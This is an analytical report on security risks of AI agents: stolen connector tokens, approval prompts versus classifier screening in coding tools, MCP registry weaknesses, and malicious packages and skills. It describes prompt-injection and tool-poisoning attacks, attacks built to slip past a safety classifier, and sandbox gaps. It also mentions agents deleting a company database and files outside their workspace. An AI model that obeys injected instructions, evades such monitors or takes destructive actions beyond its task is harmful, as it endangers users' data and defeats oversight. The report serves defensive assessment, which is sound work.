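On 24 November 2026, Google announced new controls on how AI assistants reach Gmail and its other office applications, and business customers and developers complained that the controls could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. According to KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents*, agents will have to go through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line tool from 1 February 2027. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) pairs these routes with policies for administrators. A thief can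 still misuse a stolen token on an approved route, so the controls' effect on a case like Vercel's will depend on who may approve an agent and how much access it receives.

### How long the access lasts and who can see it

None of the companies has published how long the stolen tokens were set to last, but the dates show that the access could last for months. The Vercel employee's approval could have been up to nine months old when Context.ai discovered its intruder. Drift's tokens for Salesforce worked until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them, two days after the last known theft of data.

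Removing an unused integration is therefore worthwhile even when nothing seems wrong. Sophos (2025) reported that the security company Secureworks shut down Drift and all its integrations in April 2025. The attackers were already inside Salesloft's GitHub account by then, but they did not start using customers' tokens until August. Automatic expiry of unused access would give the same protection to companies that forget to remove old integrations. It would not have protected customers who were still using Drift regularly.

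Customers can see some of the access that vendors hold. Google shows administrators which apps have accessed company data, how many employees use each one and which scopes it has, usually within two days of approval. Salesforce has a similar list. In Google's system, if an administrator restricts a service such as Gmail, Google revokes the tokens of apps that the company has not marked as trusted. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app so that other companies could check their own lists for it.

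An administrator who checked these lists would have seen the Office Suite, but the lists cannot show how a vendor stores its tokens, who on its staff can access them or whether someone has copied them.

### Why testing the model would have missed the risk

In both breaches, the attackers used the tokens directly, and no published account describes the agents following planted instructions or choosing a wrong action. A more capable or better-behaved model would not have prevented either breach. A company could have tested Drift's chat agent with hostile messages for months without finding the weakness, which was in Salesloft's GitHub and AWS accounts.

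The same thefts could have happened to software with no AI in it, so they are poor evidence that AI models are dangerous. They better illustrate how much access an agent needs to be useful. An assistant that only drafts text needs no access to a customer's accounts, but one that acts in email, files and sales records needs a token for each. Every service the vendor adds makes it a more attractive target.

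Anyone assessing such a tool therefore has to examine its connections separately from its model. The useful details are which scopes it requests, where the vendor keeps the tokens, whether the connected service can restrict which IP addresses use them, and how quickly the customer can revoke them. Sophos used Drift, the same chat agent as the companies that lost data, but had never connected it to Salesforce, so Drift held no token for Sophos's Salesforce records.

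## Approval prompts in coding tools

An agent is subject to the host's approval rules, unlike a thief with a stolen token. Coding tools long applied these rules by prompting the developer to allow or refuse a command. During 2026, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code replaced most of those prompts with an automatic check by a second AI model. OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on a sandbox, and GitHub Copilot still asks the developer.

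### What each tool does by default

The table is based on the vendors' documentation: Cursor's *Run Modes* (which lists changes up to October 2026), Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September), OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June), and VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* (November), which covers Copilot in Microsoft's code editor. The classifier is the second model, which approves or blocks an action in the user's place.

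| Tool and starting mode | Running a command | Calling a connector | Connectors defined in a downloaded project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto-review | Runs it in a sandbox if possible, otherwise asks the classifier | Asks the classifier, unless the user has already allowed the tool | Asks the user before connecting |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Runs read-only commands and asks the classifier about most others | Asks the classifier, unless a setting requires the user's approval | Asks the user about the folder, then about the connectors |
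| Codex, Auto preset | Runs it in a sandbox without network access, and asks the user before going beyond that | Asks the user if the connector labels the tool destructive, and sometimes about other tools with side effects | Starts them once the user trusts the project |
| Copilot in VS Code, Manual permissions | Runs common read-only commands and asks the user about others | Asks the user, unless a saved approval covers the tool | Can start them once the user trusts the folder |

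In October 2025, Cursor told users that every terminal command and connector call needed their approval, but on 29 May 2026 it introduced a new mode, Auto-review, as the "recommended default". Cursor's *Agent Security* still describes the older behaviour. That description is probably out of date, because Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, recorded in June that Cursor was rewriting its security pages around the new mode.

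Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In September, Enterprise customers still started in manual mode, which asks before most edits, commands and network requests. By November, Anthropic was describing auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions without limiting it to particular plans.

Codex always prompts the user before calling a connector tool labeled "destructive", but the connector's author supplies that label. If the author forgets it, the user may not see a prompt.

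Copilot's default of manual approval does not apply to sessions that work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project's files, in VS Code's separate Agents window. These sessions always run every tool call without asking. VS Code warns that a worktree does not limit access to the machine or to outside services. Techzine reported in June 2026 that VS Code had enabled Autopilot, a mode that skips prompts, by default for all users. The mode was probably made available to everyone rather than switched on, since VS Code's documentation still gives manual permissions as the starting level.

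The tools also differ in how they treat a project downloaded from the internet, which can contain settings for starting connectors. In VS Code, trusting the folder is enough to let them start. Codex behaves the same way, according to Daniel Vaughan (2026), who blogs about it. Claude Code prompts the user separately about the connectors, and Anthropic says a downloaded project cannot approve its own. Cursor prompts the user before connecting, but its option to open unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode is off by default.

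### Human approval in 1,723 MCP applications

Most smaller applications that use MCP have no approval prompt. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, searched GitHub up to June 2026 and discarded very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars. They then used a language model to pick out the applications that connect to MCP servers, which left 1,723 projects. About 69% are assistants for end users, and the rest are developer tools or software that manages connectors.

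The researchers read the code of 50 applications by hand to work out their categories, then had a language model classify the full set. The model's labels were 98.3% accurate on those 50, excluding cases where its classification was uncertain. The researchers looked for three kinds of human oversight, and an application can have more than one.

| Kind of oversight | What the application does | Share of applications |
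|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval | Holds each tool call until the user allows or refuses it | 37.2% |
| Allowed list | Lets the user choose in advance which connectors or tools are active, then runs those without asking | 77.2% |
| Logging | Records activity but stops nothing | 90.8% |

The most common combination, found in 40.0% of applications, was logging and an allowed list without an approval step. Another 20.0% had neither an allowed list nor an approval step, so the model could call any tool on any connected server.

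These figures count each software project equally, whether it has ten stars or thousands of users. The study also has no category for sandboxes or automatic screening, so the 62.8% without approval would include an application that isolates its agent well but never asks the user for approval. Some of the developer tools may run with nobody there to answer a prompt.

### How people answer the prompts

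In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Suppose a fraction *d* of prompts concern dangerous commands. If users refuse a share *f* of the safe commands and catch a share *c* of the dangerous ones, the share they approve is

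(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *c*)

If one command in a thousand is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the safe ones, they approve 96.9% of all prompts when they catch every dangerous command and 97.0% when they catch none. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating *c*, the share of dangerous commands that users catch, which determines whether the prompts protect anyone.

Anthropic measured *c* in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment without knowing what the study was about. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that answering prompts had become a habit. Developers protecting their own code might be more careful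 than these testers, but they also face many more prompts.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python".

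Fewer prompts need not mean less supervision. Experienced users may prefer to watch an agent work and interrupt when it goes wrong, which is less tedious than answering dozens of questions about harmless commands. Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval gives this some support, because it shows that they exercise judgement when asked about the direction of the work. But watching helps only if the person notices a problem in time. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, and some companies now leave agents running overnight.

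### Does an approval cover a name or its content?

Suppose a team shares a project whose settings file defines a connector called "helpdesk", which starts a program for reading tickets. After a developer approves it, someone with access to the project edits the entry to start a different program but keeps the name. If the host saved the approval under the connector's name, it starts the new program without asking. If it saved the entry's exact content, the edited entry no longer matches and the host prompts the developer again.

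Researchers found flaws in how Cursor (CVE-2025-54136) and Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536) stored or asked for consent. Check Point Research reported the Cursor flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Since then, Cursor has required a new approval for any change to a connector's entry, even an added space. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so users who read them had no particular reason to update quickly.

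Claude Code now keeps a project's connectors pending until the user approves them. If the user has not trusted the folder, it ignores approvals that the project's developers have saved in the shared settings. Before version 2.1.207, released in the summer of 2026, it still accepted approvals from one kind of local settings file in folders the user had never trusted.

Approval by content is safer, but it creates more prompts, some for trivial edits, and people who see more prompts read them less carefully. It also covers only the entry. If the entry starts the latest version of a package or points to a remote server, the connector can change while the entry stays the same. Connectors do change after people install them, and to detect this the host would also have to record the package version and the tool descriptions.

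VS Code can save an approval for one exact command or for every command that starts the same way. The second option is convenient for running tests with different inputs, but it can also lead a user to allow every Python program. Claude Code ignores such broad rules in auto mode, so the classifier still checks the commands. The command-line version of Copilot limits most saved approvals to one project, although GitHub says permanent approval of a web address applies everywhere.

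### Isolation from the rest of the machine

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts without requiring anyone to judge whether a command is safe. Codex's default sandbox lets commands change files in the current project but blocks them from using the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. The agent completed 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, so 720 would have needed a person's approval.

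Isolation is on by default in Codex and, for most commands, in Cursor. Claude Code users have to turn it on. In VS Code it is still a preview feature, which Microsoft recommends turning on where the system supports it.

The sandboxes also differ in what they block. VS Code's sandbox allows outgoing network traffic by default, so it protects files better than it prevents data theft. Cursor's sandbox blocks most of the internet but permits a long list of sites developers commonly need, including GitHub, where an attacker can have an account. By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project without asking, and those files could contain a forgotten access token. Since 1 October 2026, users have been able to require approval for those reads.

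None of these sandboxes limits what an agent does through a connector to an outside service, such as sending email or deleting a database.

### Rules set by administrators

Administrators can stop developers from loosening these settings. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that administrators could prevent VS Code and the command-line version of Copilot from skipping prompts automatically. Claude Code has a similar control, and its rules forbidding a tool apply even when a user has switched off the other checks. OpenAI's own staff cannot run Codex outside the sandbox by default, and a company-wide policy sets which internet addresses the tool may contact.

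An administrator's rule applies the same way each time, unlike the decisions of a tired developer or a classifier, but it covers only the cases somebody anticipated. The software can also fail to enforce it fully. In Copilot, a rule against a terminal command only triggers an approval prompt instead of blocking the command, and a read-only or sandboxed command may run before Copilot checks the rule. When Copilot's company-wide controls apply, VS Code disables the Claude and Codex agents by default because they cannot enforce those controls.

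Administrators can also relax a default. GitHub treats Copilot's cloud-based coding agent like an outside contributor. When the agent proposes a change, a person must approve it before GitHub runs automated workflows, which may have access to secrets. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that removes this approval step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

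### Automatic screening and its error rates

In Claude Code's auto mode, reads and most edits inside the project go ahead immediately. Other actions go to a classifier unless a rule already decides them. The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages, files or connector results the agent has read, so text in those sources cannot reach it directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

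By default, the classifier blocks production deployments and the deletion of stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent's attempt to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. For clearly dangerous commands like these, keeping the prompt as a second check would have added very little, raising the number stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

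Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

As a harder test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created attacks designed to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. OpenAI's Codex has an optional equivalent called Auto-review, the same name as Cursor's mode. It caught 90.3% of test cases in which an overeager agent did something harmful, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead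 Auto-review, and that it does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These rates are far below the 85% that Tenet Security reported for its fake Sentry errors, although the attacks were different. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks on Claude succeeded, so Claude's own resistance accounts for nearly all of its result. The test is better evidence of the value of screening in Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two thirds, from 19.03% with full access and no reviewer.

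Screening interrupts users far less often than manual approval. In OpenAI's example, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that left the sandbox and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Each review requires an extra model call, which adds a delay. Anthropic no longer charges individual and Team subscribers for these calls, but they count towards usage on Enterprise and API accounts. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

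## The public MCP registry: exposed servers and changes after installation

Approval prompts limit what an agent does with an installed connector. People find new connectors in the public MCP registry, where anyone can publish a server under a name that host applications can look up. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the whole registry in August 2026 and counted 21,643 servers with 72,606 published versions.

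### Eight weaknesses, corrected for false alarms

Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers, about two thirds. Most of the others listed no usable GitHub repository, or one that no longer existed. Kraishan left them out of the percentages instead of assuming they were safe. Kraishan then scanned the code for 31 patterns from eight classes of weakness, but did not run or connect to any of the servers.

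A pattern search produces false alarms because it can't follow what a program does with a value. It may flag a line that builds a command from text, for instance, even when no outsider can supply that text. Kraishan therefore read 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes. Another 120 checks covered files in which the scanner had found nothing, for a total of 414. The share of findings that turn out to be real is the scanner's precision, and Kraishan uses it to correct the figure for each class:

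corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × precision

The scanner flagged 1,373 servers for unauthenticated exposure, or 9.57% of those scanned. Kraishan checked 42 of these findings and 30 were real, a precision of 71%, which lowers the share to 6.83%. For command injection, only seven of 42 checked findings were real, a precision of 17%, which lowers the share from 1.06% (152 servers) to 0.18% (about 25 servers).

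| Weakness | What the scanner looked for | Flagged | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | Code that listens on every network connection, accepts requests from any web page or switches off login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Outside code that the server loads without fixing its version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch | Requests to whatever web address a caller supplies | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
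| Command injection | A caller's text that ends up in a command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority | Broader access than the server's task needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets | Unsafe handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | A caller's token that the server sends on to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | Instructions to the model hidden in tool descriptions | 0% | Nothing to check | None |

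After correction, the share of scanned servers with a high-severity weakness falls from 11.14% to about 7.6%. Most of these weaknesses are unauthenticated exposure, which Kraishan attributes to defaults. In common server templates, the open settings are the easiest to use. But the figure describes code, and a developer can run the same code behind a company firewall, where outsiders can't reach it.

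The correction removes false alarms but does not account for weaknesses the scanner missed. Two of the 120 files without findings contained a real weakness, a miss rate of 1.7%. Kraishan calls this small, but the rate is per file, and the scan covered 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, the scanner would have missed weaknesses in roughly 4,000 files. Both missed weaknesses were token passthrough, which the scanner had found in only 98 servers, so the corrected 0.54% for that class could be far too low. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

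### Why the scanner found no hidden instructions

Tool poisoning, in which a server gives an agent hidden instructions, is the MCP attack researchers discuss most, and the demonstration that exposed WhatsApp messages used it. Kraishan's scanner found no cases in 14,353 servers, which puts the statistical upper limit on the share of servers with overt cases at about 0.03%.

That limit is too low, because the scanner could check only the tool descriptions it extracted, which came from 4,238 repositories, about a third of those Kraishan downloaded. The same calculation for 4,238 repositories gives a limit of 0.09%. The detector also looks for known kinds of wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and would miss an order phrased differently. Because the scan found nothing in this class, Kraishan had no real examples to test the detector on.

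Padilla tested 414 live servers and recorded signs of tool poisoning in 47. That category is broader because it includes tools whose definitions change during a session, and Padilla warns that the counts for each category are estimates from an uncalibrated tool. Together, the two results suggest that blatant hidden instructions are rare in published code, but they don't show how often a running server sends descriptions that differ from those in its repository.

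Attackers may also have little need for the technique, because a malicious connector already handles the user's data and its own code can copy that data without influencing the model.

### Changes behind a fixed name

Suppose the registry lists a helpdesk connector that runs at one company's address. Its publisher can release a new version with the same name and a different address. A host that looks the connector up by name will then send tickets to the new address. MCP does not notify users who have already installed the connector.

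Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Just over half had changed their description, packages or address, and 40.6% had made at least one "silent" change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. The addresses of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host.

The 40.6% figure overstates the risk because it counts any rewritten description as a silent change. Of the roughly 3,600 servers in this group, 3,242 had rewritten their descriptions, and many of these edits were probably improvements. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, which is consistent with developers tidying up a first release. The 370 moves matter more because they can send a user's data to a different operator. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry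 nor a host can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

The registry's 72,606 version records also contain no tool definitions, the information that would matter most. A connector that could only read tickets last month may be able to delete them today, and the registry would not show the change. The operator of a remote server can make such a change without publishing a new version. Kraishan's figures therefore miss any change in what the tools do, though they include many harmless edits.

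### Instability, popularity and serious findings

Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one, so the servers that changed were less than 2.96 times as likely to have one. If 8% of the stable servers had such a finding, their odds would be 8 to 92, and 2.96 times those odds would correspond to about 20% of the servers that changed.

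Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both silent changes and weaknesses. The comparison does not show that the changes cause the weaknesses. Project size could also explain the link, because larger projects produce more findings and may publish more updates, and the 2.96 figure is not adjusted for size. Frequent unexplained changes are still a useful reason to inspect a connector more closely, since anyone can see them in the registry without reading code.

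Popularity is harder to interpret. Kraishan concludes that it protects only weakly, yet also calculates that a server with 1,000 stars on GitHub has about a fifth the odds of a serious finding of an otherwise identical server with none. Both statements come from the same model, which multiplies the odds by 0.78 for each unit of ln(1 + stars). One unit is a small step, and 1,000 stars is almost seven of them:

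0.78^ln(1,001) ≈ 0.78^6.91 ≈ 0.18

That comparison is between otherwise identical servers, but popular servers tend to have more code, and each one-unit increase in ln(1 + files) multiplies the odds of a finding by 1.94. In the same model, a server with 1,000 stars and 39 scanned files has about the same odds as one of the same age with no stars and two files. When size is ignored, there is almost no correlation between stars and findings. Since the model uses uncorrected findings, some of the apparent risk in large projects may be false alarms.

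Kraishan also divides the servers into ten groups by popularity. The second-lowest group has the highest rate of serious findings, at 18.6%, and the most popular group has the lowest, at 7.5%. About half the scanned servers have no stars, so the lowest groups are equally unpopular. Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest group are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers therefore can't be right. A very high star count is mildly reassuring, but the difference between zero stars and a few means little.

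### Open servers and harmful ones

Reading code does not reveal which servers strangers can reach. In July 2026, Padilla searched the internet for running MCP servers, confirmed 640 and tested 414 of them.

The best evidence of danger comes from 68 flaws that Padilla verified by hand and reported to the maintainers. In one server, a document-search tool let a caller alter its database query. Another, which fetched web pages, could also reach an internal address where a cloud provider supplies credentials. Padilla proved only that each flaw could be exploited, and nothing in the results indicates that criminals had used them.

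The finding that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth is much weaker evidence, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key. Padilla also excluded servers that rejected the initial connection with a login error, so the count left out many protected servers. In the one run that measured open access, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential.

Some of the exposed servers are probably open on purpose, as a public weather service would be. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which required no login. In a random sample of these open servers, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, which its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

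That 40.55% is consistent with Kraishan's 6.83% because it is a share of servers running on the internet. Kraishan's figure is a share of all listed code, much of which people run only on their own computers.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without authentication, identifying them largely from their names, descriptions and input formats. If all of them worked as described on ordinary machines, a stranger could take over the servers, and this would be the study's most serious result. But some may run in disposable sandboxes built to run such commands.

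Of the 464 servers in the 21 July run, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. This is not in itself a sign of harm, and it is consistent with short-lived experiments. However, only nine (22%) of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical had disappeared, so the most dangerous ones tended to stay online longer.

Servers that require a login can also be unsafe. The authentication study tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each server's OAuth setup, 325 in total. Many of the flaws could leak information or let an attacker take over a user's account.

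### Flaws that appear only when the tools run

In October, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026, *ToFu*) ran open-source servers in a sandbox and sent each tool unsuitable inputs, such as a path to a file outside the folder it was supposed to use. Their software recorded a possible flaw whenever a tool accepted such an input, which produced 508 candidates. Manual review removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates, leaving 253 flaws in 118 of 273 servers.

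About 80% of the candidates were real, compared with 56% of the findings Kraishan checked. Running the tool helps because the researchers can see what it does with the input. They also considered each tool's purpose, so they did not count a script runner as flawed for running scripts.

Most of the 253 flaws are less serious. In 115 cases, a tool returned the caller's text without making it safe to display, and in 58 a caller could insert false entries into a log. Another 64 let a caller reach files outside the permitted area. Seven let a caller direct the server to unsuitable network addresses, five could leak data, three allowed command injection and one left a temporary file behind. The low number of command injection flaws is consistent with Kraishan's corrected figure.

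Because of a file flaw, one tool for taking screenshots of web pages would also return a picture of a private file on the server's disk. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it did not own. An attacker would still have to get the harmful input to the tool, and might do so by planting an instruction in a support ticket if the agent followed it.

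The rate of 118 in 273, or 43%, does not apply to the whole registry because Ananto and colleagues considered only projects with at least ten stars, and most of those they tried to run needed outside accounts or failed to start. Their result does show that even slightly popular projects can have flaws.

### postmark-mcp: an update that copied every email

The problems described so far were developers' mistakes, but the postmark-mcp package was malicious. It let an agent send email through Postmark, and it appeared on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, where many local connectors are published. Postmark has an official connector of the same name on GitHub but had not published it on npm, so someone else could use the name there.

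The Hacker News (2025) reported that a developer using the name "phanpak" uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 two days later. Fifteen earlier versions had worked normally, but that version added one line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* gives the same two-day interval.

The package was legitimate for two days before it became malicious, though Koi, the security company that discovered the change, wrote that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" first. Koi also estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and guessed how much email each user sent. The package had 1,643 downloads in total, and a download does not prove that anyone sent email with it. Neither Koi's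 report nor Postmark's notice names a victim. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages.

OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of dangerous packages, confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. The entry appeared on 26 September, nine days after the release. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working and forwarding email, so Postmark told users to remove the package and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

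The usual safeguards would not have helped much. The connector needed permission to send email, and it used that same permission to send to the extra recipient. An approval prompt shows the user the inputs the model has chosen, but the connector added the hidden recipient afterwards. Staying on an earlier version would have protected users until they decided to update. The change was a single line in a package that appeared to work, so few of them would have had a reason to refuse the update.

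### OpenClaw's marketplace

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular as a personal assistant in early 2026. Its users add abilities by installing skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a person needed only a single instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish there.

SC Media reported that Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills had names resembling those of popular skills and told the user or the agent to install a "prerequisite" first, which was malware that stole saved passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

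Other researchers reported very different totals. The security company Antiy traced the skills it counted to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. *Technical Report* (2026) covers only cases its researchers confirmed by hand, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) summarises a study of several public registries.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) |
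| Antiy, by 5 February | Number not published with the count | At least 1,184 |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 (under 8%) |
| *Technical Report* | An archived copy of ClawHub | 76 |
| Study summarised in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 in public registries | 157 (0.16%) |

The 76 is a minimum, because the researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's total from eleven days later, so the two companies probably counted different things. Attackers often republish one skill under many names, and the total depends on whether each copy counts. *SKILLLITE* repeats Cisco's estimate that over 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of ClawHub, but the share is below 8% by Koi's figures.

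The 0.16% is a better guide to skills in general, while Koi's figures describe one marketplace during an attack. *MalSkillBench* (2026) supports this reading. It traces 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns, most of which used familiar methods of spreading malware through software downloads. One skill used a method more specific to agents, changing how the agent started up so that every later session fetched the attacker's code even if the user never used the skill again.

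### What ClawHub and other registries changed

On 2 or 3 February, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. ClawHub then began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. As OpenClaw describes the system, a language model reads the whole package and summarises what its code does. ClawHub approves skills rated harmless, blocks those rated malicious and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. It also rescans every active skill daily in case a clean one has become malicious. OpenClaw says a clean scan does not prove a skill is safe.

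Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested that admission by examining ClawHub from February to May 2026. It found five harmful skills that the new checks had not blocked. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, which made its file too large for many scanners to process. Another posed as a financial adviser and steered users to products that earned its publisher a commission. This skill downloaded its product list from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change its advice without changing the skill, and a daily scan of the package cannot detect that.

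OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. ClawHub already scanned skills with VirusTotal and ClawScan, and on 1 June it announced a screening partnership with NVIDIA that adds NVIDIA's analysis tool and documentation of what each skill does. These checks should catch more ordinary malware, but given Unit 42's five cases, they are unlikely to catch everything.

ClawHub's response went further than that of many registries. Nine of the 11 that OX Security tried had accepted its test connector without a security review. Scanning does not stop a stranger from publishing under a company's name, as happened to Postmark. A registry could prevent this by requiring publishers to prove that they control the company's website or code repository. Checking only the publisher's personal identity would have achieved less, since Koi describes the developer of postmark-mcp as a software engineer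 who used his real name.

The public MCP registry still kept no versions of tool definitions when Kraishan copied it in August 2026. Kraishan recommends that the registry start keeping them, and that host applications ask users to approve a connector again when its address moves to a different host. Until the registry changes, a host application could save the original address and warn the user if it no longer matches. Kraishan found only 441 moves to a new host in 37,160 updates, so these warnings would be rare enough for people to take seriously.

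## How flaws in connectors are disclosed

People who install a connector rarely notice when it changes, and a security flaw in it is just as hard to see, so they depend on somebody else to find the flaw, fix it and tell them. The software industry has a routine for this, but it developed around programs that people install and update themselves, and many connectors don't work that way.

### The ordinary path of a software flaw

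One example from 2026 is a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported that a crafted input could make the connector send requests to internal systems. Google fixed the flaw, and a public security advisory credits Mohiuddin and lists the affected versions as 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). The flaw is numbered CVE-2026-14540 and has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10.

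Researchers normally keep a report of a flaw private until the fix is ready, so that attackers do not learn of it while users are unprotected. Many companies run scanners that compare their installed software with the CVE catalogue, so a CVE number helps alert people who never read advisories. These scanners can miss a flaw that has no number. Barnes (2026) gave this warning in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* about two advisories for Laravel, a popular toolkit for building web applications, because neither had a number when it was published.

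MCP's official Python developer kit had the same gap. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious connector direct a host's login details to an attacker. The maintainers released a fix on 7 September 2026, but the flaw still had no CVE number on 29 September.

Users then have to install the fix, and for connectors this is often not enough. Applications that log in to a connector without a person present must also name the login service they expect. Until they do, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing". One of the two fixed versions displays a warning, but Python hides that type of warning by default.

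The TypeScript kit had similar problems in October, when its maintainers published five advisories on one day. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, explains that three of the five require developers to change their own code or settings as well as install the new version. In one case, a connector could accept a token that a login service had issued for a different service. The new version can check for this, but the check is off by default. In another, a single request could use up a server's memory, and the new limit on request size is also off until a developer sets it.

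The maintainers handled the most serious of the five problems differently. When several users shared one connection object on a server, the kit could send one user's answer to another. The updated kit blocks this sharing, so an affected server stops working until its developer rewrites the code. The failure is inconvenient, but the developer can't overlook it. A developer who installs the update but ignores the optional checks may wrongly believe that all five problems are gone.

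### Where connectors fit badly

A remote connector has no version for the customer to update. Its operator can repair it for everybody at once, which is usually faster and more reliable than asking thousands of customers to act. But the operator can also repair it without telling anyone, even though customers may still need to replace stolen credentials. A flaw that the operator repairs can still receive a CVE number. ServiceNow's shared-secret flaw received one even though the company repaired the copies it hosted.

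Prompt injection is harder to describe in an advisory. In the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, no single line of code was wrong, so neither vendor could name a version that fixed the problem.

Vendors also decline to assign vulnerability numbers to behaviour they intended, such as the items on the MCP maintainers' list of intentional behaviours. But an unsafe default can still count as a flaw and receive a number. The Python kit left protection against DNS rebinding, a trick that lets a malicious web page send requests to programs on the visitor's own computer, off by default. CIRCL's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* (2025) dates the advisory to 2 December 2025 and links it to CVE-2025-66416. The advisory's title identifies the default as the problem, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) rates its severity at 7.6.

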